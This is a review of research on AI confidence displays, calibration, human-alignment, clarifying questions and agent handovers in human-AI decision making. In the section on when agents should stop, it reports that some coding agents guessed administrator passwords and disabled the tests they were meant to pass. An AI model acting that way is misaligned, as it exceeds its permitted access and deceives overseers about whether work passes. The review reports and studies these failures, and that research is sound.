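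Li, Yang and colleagues may have got a different result because their AI was right only 70% of the time, so people had less to gain from following it. The benefit may also fade with experience. Li and Steyvers found that people learn to discount an overconfident AI when they get feedback, and Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions.

### The objection that exaggeration deceives people

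A designer who shows users 95% when the true figure is 80% gives them a false belief about the machine to change their decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the AI in their experiments can mislead people, and they don't recommend the method for practical use. But they suggest the method could work as a nudge, because people may not fully grasp what 70% confidence implies.

This kind of nudge is hard to defend if it depends on secrecy. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic calls it a red flag for manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset to find out. Many doctors would be upset to learn that their software inflated its confidence to win them over. Disclosing the exaggeration might also undo it, since a doctor who knew that 95% meant 80% could convert the figure back.

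The display that most improves people's immediate decisions may be a poor one to learn from. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely white blood cells were to be of a type that can indicate cancer. They practised with a model that was right 94% of the time and then continued without it. Among those who had seen the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model, the novices' own calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. Those who had seen well-calibrated probabilities or plain yes-or-no answers showed no such improvement.

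The novices were much too confident at first, and the cautious figures seem to have made them less confident in general. They did not learn which cells to doubt. The paper adds that this doesn't justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. It recommends keeping the accurate probability available and disclosing any adjustment made for teaching.

### A calibrated machine and a sensible doctor

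Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, looked for a reason why people might decide badly even when they use accurate confidence values sensibly. They count people as sensible if they follow a *monotone* decision rule, under which higher confidence, whether the machine's or the person's own, never makes the person less willing to act. If a doctor would treat a patient when doctor and machine are both 70% confident that treatment will help, the doctor would also treat when both are 80% confident.

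They proved that a perfectly calibrated machine can still leave every monotone rule worse than the best possible rule, even when the person's own confidence is informative. For example, suppose a doctor is either doubtful or confident that a treatment will help, the machine reports a confidence of either 0.4 or 0.6, and the four combinations are equally common. The table gives the share of patients whom the treatment helps for each combination.

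| | Machine reports 0.4 | Machine reports 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 55% | 30% |
| Doctor confident | 25% | 90% |

The machine is perfectly calibrated, because the treatment helps 40% of patients in the first column and 60% in the second. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since the treatment helps 57.5% of the patients the doctor is confident about and 42.5% of the others.

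A symptom the machine can't see could produce this pattern. Suppose the machine reads only a blood test, while the doctor examines the patient and is confident when there is a rash. If the test result is high, the rash comes from an infection that the treatment usually cures. If the result is low, the rash is more often an allergy, which the treatment doesn't help.

Assume that treating needlessly is as bad as failing to treat, so the doctor should treat whenever the treatment is more likely to help than not. The best rule is to treat when the doctor is doubtful and the machine reports 0.4, and when the doctor is confident and the machine reports 0.6. The share of right decisions is then

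$$\frac{55 + 70 + 75 + 90}{4} = 72.5\%$$

But this rule isn't monotone, because a doubtful doctor would treat at 0.4 and refuse at 0.6. A monotone rule that treats the doubtful cases at 0.4 has to treat everyone, which is right only half the time. The best monotone rule treats only when the doctor is confident and the machine reports 0.6:

$$\frac{45 + 70 + 75 + 90}{4} = 70\%$$

A doctor who knew all four percentages could rationally use the better rule. But doctors don't know them, and few would think of trusting the machine less when its confidence is higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore argue that people are unlikely to discover the best rule in cases like this.

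A better model of the same data wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The proof also covers machines whose confidence equals the true probability given all their data, because the doctor may have other information. The proof shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are.

### Human-alignment

In the example, the same confidence value means different things depending on what the doctor thinks. *Human-alignment* rules out the harmful form of this: when the machine's and the person's confidence both rise, the event they predict does not become less likely. The condition also applies when one rises and the other stays the same. If $b$ is the machine's confidence, $h$ is the person's, and $Y=1$ means that the event happens, then

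$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad\text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

The example violates this condition twice. When the doctor is doubtful and the machine's confidence is 0.4, the chance of benefit is 55%. It falls to 30% if the machine becomes more confident, and to 25% if the doctor does instead.

If the condition holds exactly, some monotone rule is as good as the best rule of any kind. When a right decision is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, and violations of the condition are at most $\alpha$, the best monotone rule loses at most $2.5\alpha$ compared with the best rule. Violations of one percentage point can therefore reduce accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The actual loss can be far smaller. In the example, the largest violation is 30 points, which would allow a loss of 75, but the best monotone rule loses only 2.5.

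A developer can achieve human-alignment by recalibrating the machine separately for each level of the person's confidence. This requires past cases for which the developer knows the machine's confidence, the person's confidence before seeing the machine's, and the outcome. The developer groups the cases by the person's confidence, then divides each group into bins by the machine's original confidence. The machine's new confidence for each bin is the share of cases in that bin in which the event happened.

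In the example, the new values are the percentages in the table. A doubtful doctor sees 55% where the machine used to report 0.4, and 30% where it used to report 0.6. A confident doctor sees 25% and 90% for the same two reports. Treating whenever the displayed value is above 50% is now a monotone rule, and it leads to the right decision 72.5% of the time. After perfect recalibration, a displayed 55% means a 55% chance whatever the person thinks, so a higher value always means a more likely event.

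These values are accurate, so they avoid the objection to exaggeration. But doctors need to know that the display already accounts for their own confidence. A doubtful doctor who sees 55% and lowers it because of those doubts would count them twice and withhold a treatment that is more likely to help than not. Human-alignment guarantees that a good monotone rule exists, but the person still has to use it.

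Human-alignment also doesn't fully explain the 2022 experiment. It depends only on the order of the machine's confidence values, and Vodrahalli and colleagues exaggerated the values without changing their order, so alignment stayed the same. The theory explains why calibration may not be enough, but exaggeration more likely helped because people were making too little use of a better adviser.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in 15,063 earlier responses from 471 people, who had done the same four tasks. The AI's confidence was almost perfectly aligned with people's in the city task, with one violation. This was also the only task in which people advised by the AI outperformed the AI alone. That fits the theory, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution until an experiment varies alignment within a single task.

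### An experiment with playing cards

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people for a game of 24 rounds. In each round, the computer picked a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, stated how confident they were that the picked card was red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's probability for red and could change their guess. They gained a point if their final guess was right, lost a point if it was wrong, and received a bonus of 12 pence for each point they finished with.

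The researchers varied alignment by changing the cards people saw. For each probability the AI gave, there were two piles, one with more red cards than the AI's figure implied and one with fewer, so the AI was right on average. One group saw fair samples, and a second saw samples that exaggerated the difference between the piles. A third saw misleading samples, with too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other. People in this third group could be more confident of red when it was less likely, like the confident doctor when the machine reports 0.4.

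A fourth group also saw misleading samples, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI separately for four levels of participants' confidence, using data from 302 of the 703 people.

| Cards that people saw | AI | Largest violation of alignment | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair samples | original | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| exaggerated difference | original | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| misleading samples | original | 0.20 | 0.036 |
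| misleading samples | recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report calibration errors in the preprint that show how different alignment and calibration are. Of the three groups with the original AI, the one with the worst alignment had the best calibration.

The researchers then checked how often people's final guess was the more common colour in the pile, which was the best guess available. When people's first guess was the less common colour, those in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than those with misleading samples and the original AI. When their first guess was already the more common colour, they kept it one or two points less often.

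Alignment may not be the only reason for the 15-point difference, because the groups also saw different cards and made different mistakes. With misleading samples, the AI disagreed with people's first guesses less often, so it had fewer chances to correct them. The researchers also calculated that the best monotone rule would have been nearly as accurate in one group as in another, so the limit that misalignment places on such rules was too small to explain the difference.

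The effect of recalibration is a fairer test, because both groups with misleading samples saw the same kinds of cards. Recalibration made people about two points more likely to end with the best guess, whether or not they had started with it. There was strong evidence that it helped people keep good first guesses, but only weak evidence that it helped them correct bad ones. A hospital might gain even less from the same amount of data, because the researchers recalibrated the AI with the true share of red cards in each pile, while a hospital would know only whether each patient had benefited.

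Results from the game also supported the assumption that people use monotone rules. On average, participants were more likely to choose red when either their own confidence or the AI's was higher. Each participant played only 24 rounds, so the researchers could not test whether this was true of individuals.

### Learning when to follow the machine

Even if a good rule exists, people have to find it through experience. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) calculated how alignment affects the difficulty of finding it. They measured *regret*, the total loss compared with someone who had used the best rule from the start.

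Suppose the person's confidence has $H$ levels and the machine's has $B$. Without alignment, each of the $H \times B$ combinations may need its own decision, and experience with one combination may reveal nothing about the others. However a person learns, there are situations in which their expected regret after $T$ decisions is at least proportional to

$$\sqrt{H \cdot B \cdot T}$$

With perfect alignment, the best rule has just one cutoff for each level of the person's confidence. For example, a doubtful doctor might treat only when the machine's confidence is above 70%, and a confident doctor whenever it is above 40%. Each new patient then helps the doctor locate one of these cutoffs, whatever value the machine reports. The researchers describe a learning method whose expected regret is at most proportional to

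$$\sqrt{H \cdot T \log T}$$

Alignment keeps the minimum regret in the hardest situations from growing with the number of machine confidence levels. Without it, going from 10 levels to 100 would make that regret about three times as large.

The researchers tested this method on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, comparing it with a program that learned each combination separately. The method with cutoffs had lower regret in all four card-game groups and in three of the four tasks, although none of them had perfect alignment. The method does not require perfect alignment, only that at each level of the person's confidence, the event does not become less likely as the machine's confidence rises. The exception, the income task, departed furthest from this condition.

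The learners in these tests were computer programs, so the result shows that alignment makes the problem easier, not that people learn faster. The calculation also assumes that the learner finds out what would have happened under either decision, but a doctor who withholds a treatment usually doesn't find out whether it would have helped. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave that harder case to future work.

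### Yes-or-no outcomes and the person's confidence

This theory covers only yes-or-no outcomes and decisions. A doctor choosing among a mole, a melanoma and a keratosis has a separate level of confidence in each, so the doctor's and the machine's confidence can't rise together on a single scale. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think it may be feasible to extend the theory to several outcomes, but they haven't done so.

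Recalibration also requires knowing how confident the person was before they saw the machine's confidence. The doctor has to form a view and record it for every patient, which takes time and rules out systems that show their advice from the start. The developer also needs enough past cases at every level of confidence. With four levels and five bins for each, 1,000 cases leave an average of 50 per bin, and a percentage estimated from 50 cases has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. The card-game researchers had about 6,200 rounds of data for the same number of bins.

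The recorded confidence may also be a poor guide to what the person knows. Doctors may mean different things by "confident", so values based on data from many doctors may not suit any particular one. A doctor's confidence can change as they use the system, which could make the earlier data out of date. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's.

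## Two-way communication between person and machine

Whoever chooses between the machine's answer and the person's, whether a doctor or a piece of software, needs to know how confident each is. If the machine reports 80% confidence, its answer is the better choice when the doctor is 60% sure, but the doctor's answer is better when the doctor is 90% sure. Human-alignment also depends on both confidence levels.

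Simple rules for choosing between a person's answer and a machine's often use the confidence of only one of them. Li and Steyvers describe the best rule for a person whose confidence never varies, which is to follow the machine when its confidence is above a *switch point*, the level at which the two are equally accurate. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) models people who keep their own answer when their self-confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise take the AI's, however confident the AI is.

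Suppose a doctor's confidence in a yes-or-no diagnosis is either 60% or 90%, and a machine's is either 65% or 95%. Both are calibrated, their errors are independent, and the four combinations of confidence levels are equally common.

| Rule | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Always follow the doctor | 75% |
| Always follow the machine | 80% |
| Follow the machine only when it reports 95% | 85% |
| Follow the doctor only when the doctor is 90% sure | 85% |
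| Follow whichever is more confident | 86.25% |

Each one-sided rule picks the worse judge in one of the four combinations. The first rule chooses a doctor who is 60% sure over a machine at 65%, and the second chooses a doctor who is 90% sure over a machine at 95%.

Comparing confidence can't settle every doubt. If someone asks for "the pink piece" and there are two, only they know which one they meant, so the machine has to ask.

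### When two heads are better than one

The best-known model of shared confidence comes from an experiment on pairs of people in *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010). Both members of a pair saw two displays of striped patches for 85 milliseconds each. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person first decided alone which display contained that patch, and if the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer.

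A person's *sensitivity*, $s$, measures how sharply their choices shift towards the right display as the contrast difference grows. In the model, each person has a noisy impression of that difference. Their confidence is the strength of the impression divided by the typical size of their own noise. The pair adds the two confidences, counting one display as positive and the other as negative, so the more confident person wins any disagreement. If the noise is independent, the signal in the sum is proportional to $s_1 + s_2$, and the noise is $\sqrt{2}$ times one person's. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

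$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The pair beats its better member only if this is larger than the better member's own sensitivity, which requires

$$\frac{s_{\text{weaker}}}{s_{\text{stronger}}} > \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$$

The table applies the formula to two pairs. The percentages are for a contrast at which the stronger member is right 84% of the time.

| Sensitivities | Pair's sensitivity | Stronger alone | Weaker alone | Pair |
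|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.8 | 1.27 | 84% | 79% | 90% |
| 1.0 and 0.3 | 0.92 | 84% | 62% | 82% |

The second pair would do better to ignore its weaker member, whose confidence adds as much noise to the sum as the stronger member's but much less signal.

The experiments matched the model well. Fifteen pairs with similar eyesight did better together than their better member did alone. The researchers then secretly added noise to one person's display in some rounds. These unequal pairs gained nothing on average, and most of those below the 0.41 ratio did worse than their better member. Fourteen other pairs learned the right answer after every round but could tell each other only which display they had chosen, and they also gained nothing. Eleven pairs who could talk but never learned the right answer did gain. In this task, then, people needed to communicate their confidence in each case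 to benefit from working together, and knowing each other's track record was not a substitute.

In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2019) repeated the task with pairs who could not speak but held linked handles that let each feel the other's force. Pairs whose members had similar ability again beat their better member, and pairs below the similarity threshold did worse. Pairs using the handles took about three seconds to agree, compared with 14 for pairs who talked. The person who got their way tended to move earlier and push harder, which suggests that speed and force conveyed confidence.

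### When the more confident party is wrong

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) reports a similar benefit without any communication. Koriat paired people who had done the contrast task separately and, for each question, took the answer of whoever was more confident. He first put everyone's confidence ratings on a common scale so that habitually confident people would not always win. The more confident answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Choosing the most confident of three people raised this to 71.9%.

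The same rule fails on questions that mislead most people. Koriat also used pairs of lines and shapes, many of which he chose because the wrong one looks longer or larger.

| Task | What most people chose | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | right line | 82% | 85% | 77% |
| Lines | wrong line | 25% | 17% | 34% |
| Shapes | right shape | 83% | 87% | 81% |
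| Shapes | wrong shape | 28% | 23% | 30% |

Koriat argues that people's confidence depends on how widely others share their answer, not on whether it is true. On a misleading question, such as whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, the more confident person is more likely to be wrong. Someone who can't tell which questions are misleading should usually still follow the more confident party, since most people are right on most ordinary questions.

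### How far these results carry over to machines

Neither experiment included a machine, and a machine can break the model's assumptions, including the assumption that both parties express confidence on the same scale. For example, the token probabilities that Poelitz and colleagues measured were far higher than the language model's accuracy. A rule that follows the more confident party would choose that language model's answer in almost every disagreement. Koriat's rescaling removes differences in average confidence, but a developer needs a record of both parties' ratings to apply it.

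The model also assumes independent errors, but a doctor and a machine reading the same blurred X-ray may make the same mistake. If the noise in their judgments has correlation $\rho$, the pair's sensitivity becomes

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a pair with sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.8 reaches a joint sensitivity of only 1.04, compared with 1.27 if their errors are independent. The weaker party then needs 73% of the stronger one's sensitivity to be any help. Koriat's misleading questions are an extreme case of shared error. A language model trained on people's writing may have learned the same common mistakes, and its confident agreement would then add little evidence.

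In one respect, software can do better than the pairs of people did. If it knows how sensitive each party is, it can give the weaker one's confidence less weight. With independent errors and the best weights, the sensitivity is

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$$

The pair's combined sensitivity under this formula is never below that of the better party, and it is 1.04 for the pair with sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.3. A weak partner therefore need not hurt the result, provided the software has a reliable measure of how weak the partner is and the person's stated confidence keeps the same meaning. Bahrami and colleagues also considered this formula for pairs of people, but their unequal pairs performed worse than it predicts.

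### How working with a machine changes self-confidence

The meaning of a person's stated confidence can change as they use the machine. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people used personal details to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and rated their self-confidence each time. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, and its confidence averaged 80%. The participants were right about 64% of the time throughout.

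Participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it and stayed closer to it afterwards. It rose in some people who had been less confident than the AI and fell in some who had been more confident. Accuracy did not change, so the shift made most people's calibration worse. About three quarters of them were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards it made them more overconfident. In the first stage, people with higher self-confidence were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship disappeared in the second and third stages.

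This matters for any system that compares the two parties' confidence. For a third of the participants, software applied Koriat's rule and chose the answer of whoever was more confident. In that group, people with worse calibration had less accurate joint decisions.

No group worked with a less confident AI or without an AI, so part of the change may have come from practice or from having a partner. Telling participants the right answer after each case weakened the effect. These participants' self-confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's in the last stage than at the start.

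### Why "I don't know" disappears

People can also signal doubt by declining to answer, which may prompt a colleague or a system to help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this signal with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline. Some could consult an AI. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

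In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. Across the experiments, when nothing was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. Accuracy would not have dropped if the AI had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, so it also replaced answers people would have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people's average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

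Paying for accuracy helped a little. In a later experiment, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder beside every question. They consulted the AI less often than unpaid participants but still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for paid participants without AI. Those with AI lost an average of about six cents per question, compared with about half a cent for those without it. Showing the advice automatically had a similar effect on declining.

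These results exaggerate the harm that a good AI would do. Answering more questions is sensible when the AI is usually right, and the researchers did not test whether people would decline to answer as rarely with such an AI. The AI's answers also carried no confidence values, so the experiments don't show whether a hedged answer would have led people to say "I don't know" more often. They do show that a person's willingness to answer after seeing advice is a poor guide to what that person knows.

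### Asking for the person's answer first

An obvious remedy is to have people record their answer and their confidence in it before they see the machine's answer. This keeps the machine's advice on the current case from influencing their first answer. It also preserves a record of cases where the person was right and the machine wrong, and gives developers the data they need to weight or recalibrate the person's and the machine's judgments.

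Answering first doesn't protect people from the influence of earlier cases. The participants in *As Confidence Aligns* always answered first, and their self-confidence still drifted. A hospital would therefore have to measure its doctors' confidence repeatedly. Where outcomes are known, telling doctors whether their own first answers were right could limit the drift.

Asking people to rate their confidence may change their answers. Marcoccia and colleagues asked for a rating after every question in one of their five experiments. In that experiment, unpaid people without AI declined only 17% of the questions, compared with 32% to 44% in the other four. The researchers suspect that the rating encouraged people to guess. A form that requires an answer and a percentage should therefore also offer "I don't know".

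None of these experiments compared answering first with seeing the advice first, so they can't show how much the order improves decisions. Answering first takes extra time, which is easiest to justify where the person often has information the machine lacks.

### Instructions that only the person can clarify

Some machine uncertainty is about what the person wants. Poelitz and colleagues studied this with their puzzle task, in which the AI chooses among 24 pieces. They rewrote the instructions at different levels of vagueness and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 how likely each piece was to be the intended one.

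The models' estimates were more uncertain when the instructions were vaguer. With the most detailed instructions, their uncertainty was equivalent to an even choice among about four pieces, and they made no errors. With the vaguest, it was equivalent to an even choice among 16 pieces, and 77% of placements were wrong. Yet the models seldom asked what the person meant. Given the original instructions and images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. When they asked, they nearly always named the pieces they could not tell apart, which makes a question easy to answer.

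Asking is worthwhile when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of the question. If $p$ is the chance that the machine has understood and the person's reply would settle the matter, the machine should ask when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{question}}$$

If making an error is ten times as bad as asking a question, the machine should ask whenever its confidence is below 90%. A model whose confidence is split among 16 pieces is far below that.

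Deciding which ordinary turns need a question is harder. The models' uncertainty only weakly distinguished their right placements from their wrong ones (AUC 0.55 to 0.66). Flagging every turn with above-median uncertainty would catch 57% to 68% of wrong placements but also flag 41% to 48% of right ones. Hedges triggered by this signal led people to reject right placements. Using it to trigger questions might do less harm, because someone who answers an unnecessary question loses a few seconds but still gets the right piece. This remains a guess, because the researchers tested people's reactions only to hedges and descriptions.

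### Clarifying questions can make people check less

Questions have a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the AI asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Each decision came with firm requirements, and two of every three answers broke one of them. In one scenario, someone needed a lock installed within a week. The AI asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, followed their choice, and recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

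| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the AI understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so they did not help people tell the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers now fitted people's preferences and fewer people asked for changes for that reason. But the extra errors that people accepted were mostly in the parts the AI had asked about. When the error was in such a part, people accepted the whole answer 60% of the time, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere, and they pointed out the error less often (23% compared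 with 37%).

People may have felt that the exchange had settled that part of the decision. They may also have liked the paragraph because it followed their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because answering a question always changed the recommendation. Participants' general trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect.

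Zheng and colleagues suggest that the software run extra checks on the parts it asked about, since it has a record of them. It could also show which requirements it has checked and which still rest on assumptions. In the lock example, a line comparing the delivery date with the deadline would direct the buyer to the mistake.

### When an agent should ask

Timing matters more when an AI works for a long time without supervision. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as repairing software or preparing a report. An agent that assumes calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal ones may build 30 steps of work on the wrong table.

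In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how such a delay affects an agent's success. They removed a necessary detail from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The first two rows come from short tasks with various online tools, and the third from code repair.

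| Missing detail | Never supplied | Supplied after 10% of the work | Supplied after 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to produce | 40% | 78% | 39% | 80% |
| Which data to use | 33% | 46% | 25% | 57% |
| A rule to follow | 56% | 81% | 68% | 81% |

An agent that doesn't know what to produce has to ask almost immediately. When it got the missing detail 30% of the way through a task, the success rate had already fallen to 50%. A missing data source was less urgent, perhaps because agents can find some data by exploring. In code repair, learning about a rule late still helped. Some of these averages come from few tasks, and the researchers always supplied the right detail, which a real user might not do.

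The researchers also let three models decide when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the session, respectively, which is much too late to resolve a doubt about the goal. Developers have since released newer models, which may time their questions differently.

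Developers can also see how often agents ask in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons for stopping were:

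| Reason the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

At most of these stops, the agent asked for something only the user could supply. More questions on harder tasks are a good sign, but the figures don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary. Claude itself also sorted its reasons for stopping into categories.

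People also communicate with the agent by interrupting it. In the same data, new users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Experienced users seem to have replaced routine approval with stepping in when they saw a problem, which only works if they can see enough of the agent's activity to notice one.

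### When an agent should stop, and what it should report

Sometimes an agent can't continue without help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put coding agents in this position by changing the computer environment around solvable repair tasks. In one case, the agent could read the code but had no permission to edit it. For each run, the researchers identified the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help. Runs could last up to 80 steps, and this point usually came within the first ten.

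Eight models produced 19,371 runs. When the agent needed outside help, it found enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, but in about a third it kept going until it ran out of steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it needed help. As in the puzzle task, the models had information about their own difficulties but did not act on it.

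When the researchers gave agents a tool for passing a problem to a person, with instructions to use it for obstacles they could not remove, the share of runs that used up every step fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Unsafe attempts after the evidence was clear fell from 3.9% of runs to 0.7%. Agents also handed over a few problems that would have gone away on a second try. Qwen3-Coder-30B hardly ever used the tool. A separate program that checked for signs of an obstacle and prompted a review worked better for that model. Once someone had removed the obstacle, the model completed 21.8% of tasks with the program, compared with 7.6% without it.

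Such a handover is a deferral in the middle of a task, so the person receives half-finished work as well as a question. "I couldn't complete the task" gives them almost nothing to act on. The form that Chen and colleagues designed asks the agent for:

- the obstacle and the evidence for it
- what the agent has already tried
- why it needs outside help, and what help
- the condition under which work can resume

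A useful report on the locked code would state that the folder is read-only, that an attempt to change its permissions failed, and that the agent can continue once an administrator restores access. It would also state that the agent has drafted a repair but not tested it. Nearly all the agents' reports named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% described the agent's progress and testing only in part. Someone who takes over from such a report may repeat finished work or, worse, assume that an untested repair works.

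A machine doesn't have to stop work every time it is uncertain. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot with two tools for reaching its user. The robot uses one to ask a question and wait for an answer, for example when two objects look alike or before it touches something personal. It uses the other to send a notice and continue working, for example when it is starting a long action. The robot can also store an answer as a standing preference so that it doesn't ask the same question again.

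## Whether people act on stated uncertainty

An accurate confidence value or a clear handover report is wasted if the person who gets it carries on as before. Researchers who study how people respond to a machine's doubt measure different outcomes:

- **Trust:** whether people say they trust the machine
- **Agreement:** how often their final answer matches the machine's
- **Selectivity:** whether they agree more often when the machine is right than when it is wrong
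- **Decision quality:** how often their final answer is right

A display can change one of these without changing the others. Suppose a machine diagnoses 100 scans and gets 80 right. Suppose also that a doctor who rejects a right diagnosis always ends up with a wrong one, while a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis finds the right one half the time.

| | Right diagnoses accepted, out of 80 | Wrong diagnoses accepted, out of 20 | Total accepted | Final diagnoses that are right |
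|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 18 | 90 | 73 |
| Same warning on every scan | 64 | 16 | 80 | 66 |
| Warning mainly on wrong diagnoses | 72 | 8 | 80 | 78 |

Both kinds of warning lower agreement from 90 to 80, so measuring only agreement would not distinguish them. The warning on every scan makes the doctor reject right and wrong diagnoses at the same rate. The doctor loses eight right diagnoses and corrects only one more wrong one, for a net loss of seven, compared with a gain of five under the targeted warning.

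Selectivity doesn't guarantee better decisions either. If the doctor never found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, the total would be 72 with or without the targeted warning.

Trust is the easiest outcome to measure but the least directly connected to what happens to patients. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of health workers and AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 did so mainly by asking people to rate it.

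### The average of 106 experiments

To find out whether people do better with AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

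$$g = \frac{\text{average score together} - \text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

with a small correction for experiments with few participants.

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

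Vaccaro and colleagues also checked whether results were better in experiments that showed people the AI's confidence.

| | Number of results | *g* compared with people alone | *g* compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shown | 101 | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| Confidence not shown | 269 | 0.66 | −0.29 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and explaining the AI's output had no significant effect either. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers "may wish to de-emphasize this line of inquiry" and study the task, the abilities of the person and the AI, and how work is divided between them.

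Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When the person was better, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

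In one experiment, participants saw an AI's prediction, sometimes with a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of example. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Information about where an AI is less accurate is more useful to someone who can do better in those cases.

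A useful display can also fail to beat the stricter baseline. If a confidence value raised the combined score of people and the AI on hotel reviews from 69% to 72%, it would have helped people, but the combination would still be worse than the AI alone.

### Why the average doesn't settle the question

The table compares different experiments, so those that showed the AI's confidence may also have differed in their tasks, participants or AIs. Results varied greatly, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the stricter comparison is due to something other than chance differences in who took part.

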